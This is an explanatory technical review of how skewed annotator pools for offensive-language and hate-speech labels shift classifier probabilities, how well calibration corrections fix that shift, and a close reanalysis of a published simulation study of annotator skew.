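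When the test included annotators the model had already seen, demographics improved its predictions a little and identification numbers improved them much more. Neither helped more than negligibly when the annotators were new. The small improvement from demographics came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. Their profiles identified them individually, and the model had learned each person's labeling habits. Predictions for people with common profiles did not consistently improve.

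Kumar and colleagues also found that individuals differ more than groups do. They adjusted the cut-off on Perspective's scores to predict which comments someone would want to see. Personal cut-offs raised accuracy from 0.37 to 0.68, while cut-offs for age groups raised it to 0.44 and cut-offs for political groups did not improve it. The 0.68 is probably too high, since they seem to have tested each personal cut-off on the same 20 comments they used to choose it.

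Another way to measure the role of demographics is to divide up the variation in labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that 92% of the variation in sexism labels was between tweets, leaving 8% for annotators' demographics and everything else. Most of the variation should be between tweets, since some are blatantly sexist and others harmless, so the small remainder is weaker evidence against a demographic effect than it seems. If a skewed pool added ten percentage points to the label rate of every tweet, the differences between tweets would not change.

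In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared people who had rated the same item. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation between ratings of the same item in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

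### From individual labels to a pool's average

Even with percentages this small, a trait can move the average label of a pool while being almost useless for predicting one person's label. Wang and colleagues divide each label into three parts: how people in general see the item, a shift associated with the annotator's demographic profile, and a personal remainder. The personal remainders average out as annotators are added, but the demographic shift stays the same size because additional annotators from an overrepresented group share it.

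If half of all people find a comment offensive, two equally large groups can explain 6.2% of the variation in labels only if their label rates differ by about 25 percentage points, since 0.25² is roughly 0.062. One group might be at 62.5% and the other at 37.5%. If the 62.5% group made up half of the public but 80% of the pool, the pool's label rate would be 7.5 points too high. Real errors of this kind may be smaller, because Wang and colleagues' 6.2% is the highest figure for any trait, and D3CODE has traits with more than two groups. Similarly, two groups whose label rates differ by about 18 points would be expected to produce a difference of 3.1 points in agreement.

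The Wikipedia data give a more modest example, which can be calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures. If a website's users are all native English speakers but half of its annotators are not, the annotators would label 14.4% of comments toxic, while native speakers would label 16.9%. The annotators would apply about one-seventh fewer toxic labels than native speakers, although an annotator's first language explains only about half a percent of the variation in labels.

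Wang and colleagues also tested their argument with language models that predict people's labels. Adding demographic profiles to the prompts barely changed accuracy on individual labels (0.587 without them, at best 0.589 with them), but cut the squared error on the whole population's average from 0.191 to about 0.13. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because a model given only the text may produce the same yes or no for every annotator, while a range of profiles produces a mixture of answers, whose average tends to be closer to the population's.

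A real difference between groups can also leave the average almost unchanged. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, LGBTQ+ people had among the highest odds of applying the label, but their share of the raters was about nine percentage points above their share of the public. For a comment with a 30% label rate, that raises the pool's rate by one point. The raters were also less religious than the public, which would lower the rate by up to 1.4 points, so the two skews roughly cancel.

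With only three annotators for each language, as in *ToxiREX*, one unusually strict person can matter more than any demographic skew.

### Attitudes and the comments themselves

Demographics may predict labels poorly because they only roughly indicate what people believe. In Sap and colleagues' first study, annotators' racist beliefs were much more closely related to their ratings of anti-Black posts than their race was. Orlikowski and colleagues point to another study in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. They couldn't test this themselves because the only annotator traits in all five of their datasets were age, gender, race and education.

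Maurer and colleagues compared the two kinds of trait in four datasets of harmful language. Their statistical model included up to 19 facts about each annotator, more than 300 features of the texts, and combinations of the two, and it shrank small or uncertain effects towards zero. In POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech, no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own. In D3CODE, one attitude had a clear effect in both random halves of the annotators: how much importance people place on protecting the vulnerable from harm. In samples of Kumar and colleagues' data, the consistent predictors were whether people were fine with seeing a comment and whether they wanted it removed, but those answers are so close to the toxicity rating that they hardly explain it.

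Annotators' traits often mattered only in combination with other traits or with the content of a comment. In POPQUORN, older annotators' ratings rose more with the number of hateful words in a comment than younger annotators' ratings did. In Measuring Hate Speech, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among strong conservatives, but higher ratings among strong liberals. An average over all comments and all political views would hide both patterns. Only about half of the effects that Maurer and colleagues found in one half of D3CODE's annotators also appeared in the other half, so any single combination deserves some suspicion.

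Differences between annotators may also depend on whom a comment targets. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed 135,556 labels from 8,472 MTurk workers, also from Measuring Hate Speech. For each trait, they compared how people with and without it labelled the same posts, taking into account which group each post attacked. They report widespread differences that vary greatly in strength, although some groups were too small for reliable comparison. This is compatible with the analysis by Maurer and colleagues, since a trait can change how people judge attacks on certain groups without changing their average rating.

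Asking annotators about their attitudes can be quick. In their second study, Sap and colleagues replaced each attitude scale with a single question. Comparing the answers with the public's is harder, because a census records people's ages but not their views on free speech. A developer would need a survey that asked a representative sample of the target population the same questions.

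## How does a skewed pool change a classifier's probabilities?

A text classifier learns from comments and votes, with no information about who voted. If the annotators in the pool vote differently from the public, the classifier learns that difference from the average vote on each comment.

### From votes to outputs

Suppose the annotator pool consists of several groups. Group *i* makes up a share *S*ᵢ of the pool, and its members call a given comment offensive at a rate *p*ᵢ. If each vote comes from a randomly chosen annotator, the chance that it is "offensive" is the pool label rate:

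*r* = Σ *S*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

A classifier that outputs *q* for this comment then has an average cross-entropy penalty, or log loss, of

−[*r* log *q* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *q*)]

The slope of this penalty is (*q* − *r*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative when *q* is below *r* and positive when *q* is above it, so the penalty is lowest only at *q* = *r*. Training does not use the population label rate, Σ *P*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, which replaces each group's share of the pool with its share of the population, *P*ᵢ.

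Suppose 30% of people in group A and 70% of people in group B call a comment offensive, and the population is half A and half B.

- Population label rate: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50
- Pool that is two-thirds A: 0.667 × 0.3 + 0.333 × 0.7 = 0.433
- Pool that is three-quarters A: 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.40

With the last pool, an output of 0.40 has an average penalty of 0.673, while 0.50, the right answer for the public, has a penalty of 0.693. Training would therefore move a classifier that started at 0.50 toward 0.40. Eckman and colleagues used the same two skewed mixtures in their simulation.

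For the pool that is three-quarters A, the two-group formula for composition bias gives an error of (0.25 − 0.50) × (0.7 − 0.3) = −0.10. Only the label rates in this formula vary between comments. The table applies that pool to five invented comments.

| | A's label rate | B's label rate | Population label rate | Pool label rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Comment 2 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
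| Comment 3 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Comment 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Comment 5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The pool gives exactly the right probability for Comment 4, on which the groups agree, and too high a probability for Comment 5, which offends group A more than group B.

The label rates and the location of the lowest penalty follow from mathematics alone. Concluding that a classifier will output 0.40 for Comment 1 also requires assuming an ideal model, one flexible enough to give every comment its own probability and trained on so many votes that chance no longer matters. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) proves more generally that if a model can represent the true label probabilities, those probabilities are the only outputs that minimise its expected cross-entropy. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, but they are trained towards the same probabilities.

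### Wrong shares and untypical members

So far, A's annotators have voted like everyone else in group A. If they don't, each group needs two label rates, *a*ᵢ for its annotators and *w*ᵢ for the whole group. The total gap between pool and population then splits into two sums:

Σ *S*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − Σ *P*ᵢ*w*ᵢ = Σ (*S*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ)*a*ᵢ + Σ *P*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ)

The sum with *S*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ on the right side of the equation is composition bias, and the sum with *a*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ is within-group selection. Demographers have split differences between rates this way since the 1950s. The equation is an identity, so it requires no assumption about the classifier.

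Suppose the annotators' rates for Comment 1 are still 0.3 and 0.7, but the whole groups' rates are 0.36 and 0.74, because people who dislike abuse avoid this work. The population label rate is now 0.55, and the pool's is still 0.40. Composition bias accounts for 10 points of the 15-point gap, and within-group selection accounts for the other 5. A developer who corrected only the groups' shares would get 0.50.

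The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the rates in the whole groups were 0.2 and 0.6, the population label rate would be 0.40, and the skewed pool would match it by chance. Correcting the pool's shares would then create a 10-point error. Something like this happens in surveys. *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (Mercer, 2017) cites a comparison in which weighting increased the error of 12 out of 17 online samples.

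How much of a gap counts as within-group selection depends on how finely the developer groups people. If heavy forum users are more tolerant than other people their age, a developer who groups annotators only by age will attribute the gap to within-group selection, while one who also groups them by time spent on forums will attribute part of it to composition bias. To avoid selection bias altogether, according to Mercer, the researcher must have measured every trait that affects both who takes part and what they answer, the sample must have the right mix of those traits, and no kind of person with distinct answers can be missing. If a group has no annotators, *a*ᵢ doesn't exist for it, and adjusting the shares can't supply its opinion.

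Nobody has an official count of what the public finds offensive, so both parts of the gap are hard to observe for a real annotator pool. They are easier to observe for vaccination, which has official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with those records. After weighting, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey matched the public in education and race but still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten points in late May 2021. Its respondents apparently differed from other people with the same education and race, perhaps in their politics or in how rural their area was.

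### More votes from the same pool

More votes reduce the scatter but not the skew, which limits what they are worth. For Comment 1, the average of *n* votes from the pool that is three-quarters A has an expected squared error of

0.10² + 0.24/*n*

where 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6, the variance of a single vote. However large *n* becomes, the squared error stays above 0.01. A random sample of 25 members of the public would have the same squared error, because 0.25/25 is also 0.01. A million votes from this pool are therefore worth no more than 25 votes from the right people. With the milder skew, two-thirds A, the equivalent number is 56.

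Bradley and colleagues found an even worse exchange rate in practice. A survey of Facebook users had about 250,000 responses a week, but in April 2021 its estimate of vaccine uptake was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. They write the error of any sample as

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

where *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the size of the sample, *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers, and *ρ* is the correlation between taking part and answering "yes". When *N* is huge, a tiny correlation is enough to cause trouble. Suppose all 17,280 of the raters that Kumar and colleagues recruited had labelled one comment that divides the 255 million American adults evenly. A correlation of just 0.0016 between being a rater and finding the comment offensive would shift the result by 10 points.

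The designers of one of the surveys replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number shows whether a survey suits every purpose. They estimated their survey's effective size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week when it is used to decide which areas need resources. A skewed annotator pool could likewise be good enough for ranking comments, provided that the skew affects all of them similarly. But the skew can differ between comments. The pool gives Comments 3 and 5 the same label rate, although the public finds Comment 3 much more offensive. Bradley and colleagues found a similar problem in the Facebook survey, whose ranking of states by vaccine uptake had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking in March 2021, though this rose to 0.78 by May.

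### Why accuracy barely changes

A yes-or-no decision changes only if the skew moves a comment across the threshold, usually 0.5. If a skewed pool lowers every output by 10 points, the decision changes only for comments with a population label rate between 0.5 and 0.6. In the table, only Comment 2 moves clearly from one side to the other. The outputs for Comments 3 and 5 are also wrong, but both comments remain "offensive". (Comment 1 is a tie among the public, so neither decision is wrong.)

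Few real comments are that close to the 50% line. Of the 3,000 tweets that Eckman and colleagues used, 267 had between 40% and 60% of votes for "offensive", so a 10-point band within that range would contain perhaps 4% or 5% of the tweets. A uniform shift of 10 points would raise the absolute calibration bias of an otherwise perfect classifier from 0 to about 0.10, but reduce its accuracy against the public's majority labels by only 4 or 5 points.

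The loss in accuracy is even smaller if the test labels are single votes from members of the public. When 55% of people find a comment offensive, "offensive" agrees with 55% of them and "not offensive" with 45%, so the wrong decision lowers accuracy on that comment by only 10 points. Across all the tweets, the loss is less than half a percentage point.

Accuracy reveals a skew when the skew moves many comments across the threshold used to measure it. If a site removes comments scoring above 0.8, the same 10-point shift would make it wrongly keep those with population label rates between 0.8 and 0.9. These errors would not change accuracy measured at 0.5, because the comments would still score above 0.5.

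### What majority labels do to the shift

For Comment 2, the label rate is 0.55 in the population and 0.45 in the pool. An ideal classifier trained on soft labels, or on every vote as a separate example, would output a probability 10 points too low. With majority labels, the error depends on how many people vote. The table shows the average majority label across many comments with these label rates, which is also what an ideal classifier would output.

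| Votes per comment | Voters from the public | Voters from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 101 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1,001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With enough annotators, the majority label for a comment like this flips from 1 to 0, and a 10-point difference of opinion becomes a difference of almost 100 points in the output. Adding annotators doesn't help with soft labels, but with majority labels it makes the error larger. The column for the public shows the exaggeration that majority labels usually cause.

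For most other comments, majority labels hide the skew. A majority of both the pool and the public would label Comment 3 "offensive", so with many voters its label is 1 either way. If population label rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a 10-point skew would shift nearly all soft labels by 0.10 but flip only a tenth of the majority labels. The average change is about the same, but majority labels concentrate it on the comments that divide people most evenly.

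In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) derived this exaggeration mathematically for logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a raw score for each item by adding up its weighted features. In their model, training on every label recovers the correct weights, while training on majority labels multiplies them by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of annotators. Once there are many annotators, quadrupling their number therefore roughly doubles every raw score. The classifier is then approximately calibrated to the chance that a majority votes a certain way. They assume that annotators agree about which items are exactly 50–50 and differ only in how consistently they label the rest, so their result covers the exaggeration but not a dispute like the one between A and B, who set different thresholds.

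### Corrections after training

Temperature scaling can't undo a skew in a yes/no label. It divides the classifier's raw score, *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*, by a positive temperature *T*. A probability below 0.5 has a negative score, which stays negative after the division, so no temperature can raise the 0.45 for Comment 2 to 0.55.

A single temperature also can't correct all the outputs that are already on the correct side of 0.5. If the skew has lowered every probability by 10 percentage points, a comment at 0.2 should move up to 0.3, which is closer to 0.5, and a comment at 0.8 should move up to 0.9, which is further from it. Changing the temperature moves both towards 0.5 or both away from it.

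What the skewed classifier lacks is an intercept, a constant added to every raw score. Platt scaling, an older method, has one: it replaces *z* with *cz* + *b* and fits both numbers to new labels. Adding a constant to the raw score multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. For Comment 1, the odds have to rise from 0.4/0.6 to 0.5/0.5, a factor of 1.5. Here is what that factor does to all five comments, next to two temperatures:

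| | Population label rate | Classifier's output | *T* = 2 | *T* = 0.5 | Odds × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Comment 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Comment 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Comment 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Comment 5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The intercept almost completely corrects the first three comments, but it adds error to Comment 4, which needed no correction, and increases the error on Comment 5. It lowers the average error from 0.07 to 0.04, while both temperatures raise it. An intercept works well when the groups disagree in the same direction about most comments, and most strongly about those near 0.5, where adding a constant changes the probability most. It can't correct Comments 3 and 5 differently because they have the same score.

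*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of raw scores that never changes which category comes first. Temperature scaling therefore preserves accuracy, but it can't correct wrong decisions caused by the skewed pool.

Evidence also comes from image classifiers, whose labels are mostly uncontroversial. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that after temperature scaling, the average prediction for each category still differed systematically from its true frequency. Adding a constant for each category greatly reduced the difference. They wanted to adapt classifiers to a change in how common each category is, as when an outbreak makes a disease more frequent but leaves its symptoms the same. The standard adjustment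 for that case also multiplies the odds by a constant, but it isn't necessarily right for a skewed pool, where the comments stay the same and the votes on them change by amounts that vary between comments.

Any form of the correction must be fitted to votes from the target population, or at least to votes adjusted to represent it. A developer who fits an intercept to more votes from the skewed pool will get a value near zero, because the classifier already matches that pool. A more flexible correction can even do worse than a simpler one when it is fitted to the wrong labels. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, the most flexible correction fitted to majority labels matched people's actual votes less well than temperature scaling did.

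### Where real classifiers depart from the ideal

A real classifier may be too simple to give each comment its own probability. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single feature. Items of one category are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and items of the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second category is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, so its probabilities are wrong almost everywhere, even with unlimited data.

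A crude model may assign a skewed pool's error to the wrong comments, but if it has an intercept and training minimizes the cross-entropy, it will still reproduce the pool's overall rate of "offensive" votes. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a raw score is the output minus the label. With an intercept, these differences sum to zero over the training set at the minimum, so the average output equals the average label.

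Large neural networks have the opposite weakness, because they are flexible enough to memorise a small training set. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks made fewer classification errors than older ones but were worse calibrated, generally because they were overconfident. Błasiok and colleagues argue that this applies mainly to networks trained repeatedly on small datasets, and that networks trained on enormous ones are often well calibrated. Mattei and Loureiro caution that overfitting doesn't fully explain overconfidence. A developer who adapts a large language model to a few thousand labelled tweets is still training on a small dataset.

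A network that perfectly memorises majority labels outputs 0 or 1 for each training comment. If it is trained on twelve separate votes per comment instead, the penalty is lowest when its output matches the observed share, such as 5/12, so memorising produces noisy probabilities rather than certainty. This noise can be larger than the skew on any one comment, but it averages out across similar comments.

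Overconfidence can also hide part of the skew's effect. If a network doubles every raw score (the *T* = 0.5 column), its error on Comment 1 grows from 10 points to 19, but its error on Comment 3 shrinks from 10 points to 3 because the exaggeration pushes the output back up. Across the five comments, the overconfident network has an average error of 0.14 with the skewed pool and 0.09 with a representative one. The skew therefore appears to add 0.05 to the average error, whereas it adds 0.07 for an ideal model. An experiment to isolate the pool's effect has to keep the network and its training settings the same for every pool, and even then the measured effect depends partly on that network.

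## What did the simulation of skewed annotator pools find?

Eckman and colleagues trained the same RoBERTa network on votes from representative and skewed pools of simulated annotators to isolate the pool's effect. With skewed pools, the network's average prediction for offensive language was too low, and the error grew as the simulated groups disagreed more, reaching up to roughly 12 percentage points. Its yes-or-no decisions were about equally good with either kind of pool. The results for hate speech were erratic, and the network trained on the representative pool did worst at some levels of disagreement.

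Earlier versions of the paper gave these calibration results the name and formula of ACB, the average gap between prediction and vote share on each tweet. The numbers actually came from a different calculation. After Narjes Tahaei, a researcher at Concordia University in Montreal, found the mistake, Eckman and colleagues kept the numbers and renamed the measure mean calibration bias (MCB):

MCB = |(1/*n*) Σ *q*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σ *p*ᵢ|

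Here *q*ᵢ is the model's probability for tweet *i* and *p*ᵢ is the share of people who said yes. Because the averaging comes before the comparison, errors in opposite directions cancel across the whole test set, not just within a bin. The main results therefore show whether a model gets the overall rate of offensive tweets right, but not the probability for a particular tweet.

### Four versions of the votes

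The simulation started from real votes collected for *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), in which 917 Americans on Prolific labelled 3,000 tweets. Each tweet received 15 yes-or-no votes on whether it was offensive and 15 on whether it was hate speech. Eckman and colleagues drew 12 of the 15 at random and used the share of yes votes among them as the tweet's starting rate, *p*.

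They then imagined a population with equal numbers of two types of people. Type A is less likely than average to say yes and type B is more likely, by the same amount *β*:

- A's rate = max(*p* − *β*, 0)
- B's rate = min(*p* + *β*, 1)

The researchers tried six values of *β*, from 0.05 to 0.30, so the two types differ by 10 to 60 percentage points. The limits at 0 and 1 prevent impossible rates, such as the rate of about −0.12 that type A would otherwise have if one annotator in 12 said yes and *β* is 0.2. This cutoff, called clipping, affects several of the results.

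The simulation generated random votes for each tweet at these rates. The table shows the four training sets and the share of yes votes expected in each if clipping has no effect.

| Training set | A votes per tweet | B votes per tweet | Expected share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | *p* |
| Two-thirds A | 6 | 3 | *p* − *β*/3 |
| Three-quarters A | 9 | 3 | *p* − *β*/2 |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each counted twice | *p* |

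Eckman and colleagues made the two-thirds-A set by randomly deleting three B votes per tweet from the representative set. They then added three new A votes per tweet to make the three-quarters-A set, which has as many votes as the representative set, so the amount of data can't explain a difference between those two. The adjusted set is the two-thirds-A set with every B vote copied once. This is the simplest case of their proposed remedy, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which copies votes from underrepresented groups until the shares match the population.

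They used 2,000 tweets for training, 500 for choosing the best version of each model during training, and 500 for testing. (The corrected paper mentions a subset of 2,500 tweets in one place, but the rest of its description adds up to 3,000.) Each vote was a separate training example. Because a network's results depend partly on its random starting point, they trained five copies for each combination of training set, label and *β*, 240 training runs in all, and averaged the scores.

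### Offensive language

For offensive language, MCB rose with *β* in both skewed sets. It was lower in the representative set and did not rise with *β*. MCB in the adjusted set stayed close to that in the representative set.

At the largest *β*, 0.3, the formulas in the table predict errors of 10 points for the two-thirds-A set and 15 for the three-quarters-A set. Eckman and colleagues published their results as charts rather than tables, and the errors on this chart reach only about 12 points.

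Clipping can explain the shortfall. If none of the 12 original annotators called a tweet offensive, type A's rate stays at 0 while type B's rises to 0.3. The yes share in the three-quarters-A set is then 7.5%, or 7.5 points too high. If all 12 called a tweet offensive, B's rate stays at 1 while A's falls to 0.7, and the yes share is 77.5%, or 22.5 points too low. The average error therefore depends on how many tweets have original shares near 0 or 1. *Correcting Annotator Bias in Training Data* (2025), the first version of the study by Eckman, Ma and colleagues, reports that a quarter of the tweets had an "offensive" share of 0.167 or less and a quarter had 0.917 or more, with an average of 0.564. A distribution that fits these figures produces average errors of 8 or 9 points in the two-thirds-A set and about 12 in the three-quarters-A set. The training votes are consistent with the 12-point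 figure, because their yes share ranges from about 56% down to about 44%.

The network's average prediction shifted about as much as its training votes did. This is almost guaranteed, because minimising the cross-entropy makes the average output equal the average label in the training data. The experiment confirms that the error carries over to new tweets and that copying the B votes removes it, but a correct average is only weak evidence that the individual probabilities are right.

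The first version also reports ECE, which is computed bin by bin and so gives some finer evidence. For offensive language, ECE diverged as *β* grew in the skewed sets but was fairly stable in the representative and adjusted sets, which did not differ significantly from each other.

The corrected paper adds the true ACB for offensive language, which ranges from about 0.12 to 0.24. The smallest value is about as large as the largest MCB. The model's error on a typical tweet's vote share is therefore larger than its error on the overall rate, although part of the error on each tweet is unavoidable noise from having only 12 votes per tweet.

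It is unclear how ACB changed with *β*. Eckman and colleagues write that the error increases, but their explanation implies that it would shrink: a larger *β* pushes vote shares towards 0 and 1, where a confident model's predictions come close to them. They also write that the pattern resembles that of the accuracy scores more than that of MCB, which suggests that ACB did not differ clearly between the four training sets. An increase seems more plausible, because in a pool with both types, clipping moves the vote shares of one-sided tweets away from 0 and 1. At *β* = 0.3, a tweet that nobody originally called offensive gets 15% yes votes in the representative set, so a model that learned those votes perfectly would be 15 points away from the original share.

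### Why the accuracy scores barely moved

The study measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tweets a model flags that really carry the label, and recall is the share of the tweets carrying the label that the model flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For offensive language, the F1 scores lie between about 0.80 and 0.92, with no strong differences between the training sets. A skewed pool changes few decisions because few of the 3,000 tweets had exactly seven yes votes out of 12. Even at *β* = 0.3, those are the only tweets on which an ideal model trained on either skewed set would switch from yes to no. (Tweets with six yes votes are ties.) For a tweet with eight yes votes, the predicted probability falls from 0.67 to 0.57 or 0.52, which is still above one half.

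In the first version, Eckman and colleagues found the same pattern with ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a random "yes" item above a random "no" item. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering them all by the same amount doesn't change it.

F1 fell as *β* grew for all four sets, including the representative one. Eckman and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing bias in the annotations. But for most middling tweets, a randomly chosen annotator from the representative set still votes yes with probability *p* regardless of *β*, because half of the annotators are as far above *p* as the other half are below it. The fall probably comes from the clipped tweets, where a larger *β* adds yes votes to harmless tweets and no votes to blatant ones, which makes the votes harder to predict for any mix of annotators.

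### The hate speech results

With hate speech votes, the adjusted set did no better than the skewed sets on calibration or F1. For *β* between 0.10 and 0.20, the other three sets all had a lower average MCB than the representative set.

Eckman and colleagues think the cause is probably the rarity of hate speech in the data, combined with how they set up the simulation. They argue that the small number of yes votes may outweigh the effect of the annotators, and that calibration measures can be less reliable for rare categories.

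They put the share of hate speech votes at 16.7%, but this seems to be the figure for the median tweet. The table in the first version gives a median of 0.167 and a mean of 0.301. The source data support the mean. Kern and colleagues report that between 26.8% and 33.5% of votes were for hate speech, depending on how they presented the task, so such votes were not especially rare.

Skewing the annotator pool also changed the training votes. At the largest *β*, the share of hate speech votes ranged from about 24% in the most skewed set to about 34% in the representative one. This 10-point spread was nearly as wide as the 12-point spread for offensive language, so the scarcity of hate speech did not cancel out the effect of the annotators.

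Clipping offers another explanation. The next table shows the expected share of hate speech votes at *β* = 0.2.

| Hate speech votes out of 12 | Original share | Representative or adjusted | Two-thirds A | Three-quarters A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

For tweets with at most one hate speech vote, the skewed sets come closer to the original share than the representative set does. This is because type A's rate is clipped at 0, so it can't fall further, while type B's can still rise, and the representative set has the most B votes. At least half of the tweets had at most two hate speech votes, so clipping at 0 is widespread. Offensive language has about as much clipping, but at both ends of the range, so the extra yes votes on harmless tweets roughly offset the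 missing ones on blatant tweets, and the representative set's average stays near its original level.

This explanation works only if Eckman and colleagues compared the predictions with the original shares. If they compared them with the votes in the representative set, that set would be correct by definition, however much clipping had occurred. The two versions of their paper describe the benchmark differently. The first uses the share of labels in the representative set, which they call their gold standard. The formula in the corrected version uses *p*, which they define as the share among the 12 original votes, but the accompanying sentence describes it as the frequency in the population.

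The hate speech results help to settle this. For a distribution of tweets that matches the published quartiles and mean, *β* = 0.2 puts the representative set almost 3 points above the original average, the two-thirds-A set 2 or 3 points below it, and the three-quarters-A set about 5 points below. Measured against the original shares, the first two sets would be about equally far off. The three-quarters-A set would still look worst, unless all the models predicted slightly too much hate speech on the test tweets. If every model's predictions were a little over one point too high, the representative set would look worst instead.

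An excess of that size could easily arise by chance. If predictions typically miss a tweet's vote share by 0.2, their average over 500 tweets has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the benchmark were instead the representative set's own votes, the skewed sets would be about 5 and 8 points too low, and the shared excess would have to be more than 4 points. The original shares are therefore the more likely benchmark.

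Clipping can't explain why the adjusted set had a lower MCB than the representative set. The two sets have the same expected votes, so clipping should have produced the same excess in both. The difference presumably comes from chance in the simulated votes or in the training.

Overrepresenting type B annotators instead would help test whether clipping or rarity caused the erratic results for hate speech. In a footnote to the first version, Eckman and colleagues mention that this skew would have caused the opposite problem with offensive language. For hate speech, extra B votes and clipping at 0 would both push the average up, so the skewed sets should do clearly worse than the representative one. If rarity were the cause, the results should stay erratic. A new simulation could also avoid the problem caused by clipping by comparing the predictions with the average of the A and B rates, or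 by having the two types shift each tweet's log-odds, since no shift in log-odds can take a probability below 0 or above 1.

### Tweets that divided the original annotators

The simulation uses the same *β* for every tweet, which Eckman and colleagues consider an oversimplification. They expect an annotator's background to matter more for unclear tweets, because psychologists have found that people rely more on personal rules of thumb when information is ambiguous. They therefore repeated the training and testing on tweets with a *p* between 0.4 and 0.6 (267 for offensive language and 360 for hate speech).

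In this subset, both labels showed the expected pattern. The representative and adjusted sets had similar MCB, and both did better than the skewed sets. Eckman and colleagues take this as support for their view that rarity caused the trouble with hate speech. But selecting this subset also removed all the clipping, because with a *p* of 5/12 to 7/12 and a *β* of at most 0.3, neither type's rate reaches 0 or 1. The result is therefore consistent with either rarity or clipping as the cause.

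The errors were also much smaller than they should have been. Without clipping, the three-quarters-A set should be 15 points too low at *β* = 0.3, and its share of yes votes for offensive language did fall from about 50% to about 35%. Yet the charted MCB for these tweets never exceeds about 5 points.

One possible reason is that the models had too little training. If the researchers split the 267 tweets in the same proportions as before, about 178 were for training, with up to 12 votes each. In batches of 32 votes, five passes through this data would take about 335 steps (or about 450 for the 360 hate speech tweets). The published settings raise the learning rate gradually over the first 500 steps, so training would have ended before it reached its intended value. An undertrained model may still give most tweets a probability near 0.5, which happens to be close to the right answer for this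 subset.

The F1 scores suggest that these models learned little about which tweets people would call offensive or hateful. They range from about 0.25 to 0.50, and tossing a coin for each tweet would score about 0.5. The study's first version describes higher F1 for the representative and adjusted sets than for the skewed sets on offensive language, with no clear pattern for hate speech. The corrected paper instead describes signs of an advantage for hate speech and no difference for offensive language. With the same split, the test sets would contain only about 45 tweets for offensive language and 60 for hate speech, so a few tweets could change these patterns.

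### How well the simulation represents real annotators

Eckman and colleagues created only one version of each training set for each *β*, and they acknowledge that a fuller simulation would draw the votes many times. This is a minor weakness for the main MCB results, because with 24,000 training votes the standard error of the overall yes share is at most 0.3 points, compared with errors of up to 12 points for offensive language. It matters more for hate speech, where the differences to explain are only a few points. The shaded bands on their charts show the variation among the five copies of each model, but not how much the scores would have changed with another draw of votes or another set of test tweets.

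A more serious limitation is that the invented annotators can differ much more than real groups do on average. Eckman and colleagues write that their range of *β* covers most reasonable situations, but *β* is only half of the difference between the types. At a *β* of 0.3, if 20% of type A would call a tweet offensive, 80% of type B would. The largest demographic difference in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, over the importance of religion, was about 14 points for a comment with a 30% label rate, which corresponds to a *β* of 0.07. At that value, the skewed sets would be 2 to 4 points too low, near the left edge of the charts, where the training sets differ least. Individual comments can divide groups far more sharply, as the regional splits in D3CODE show.

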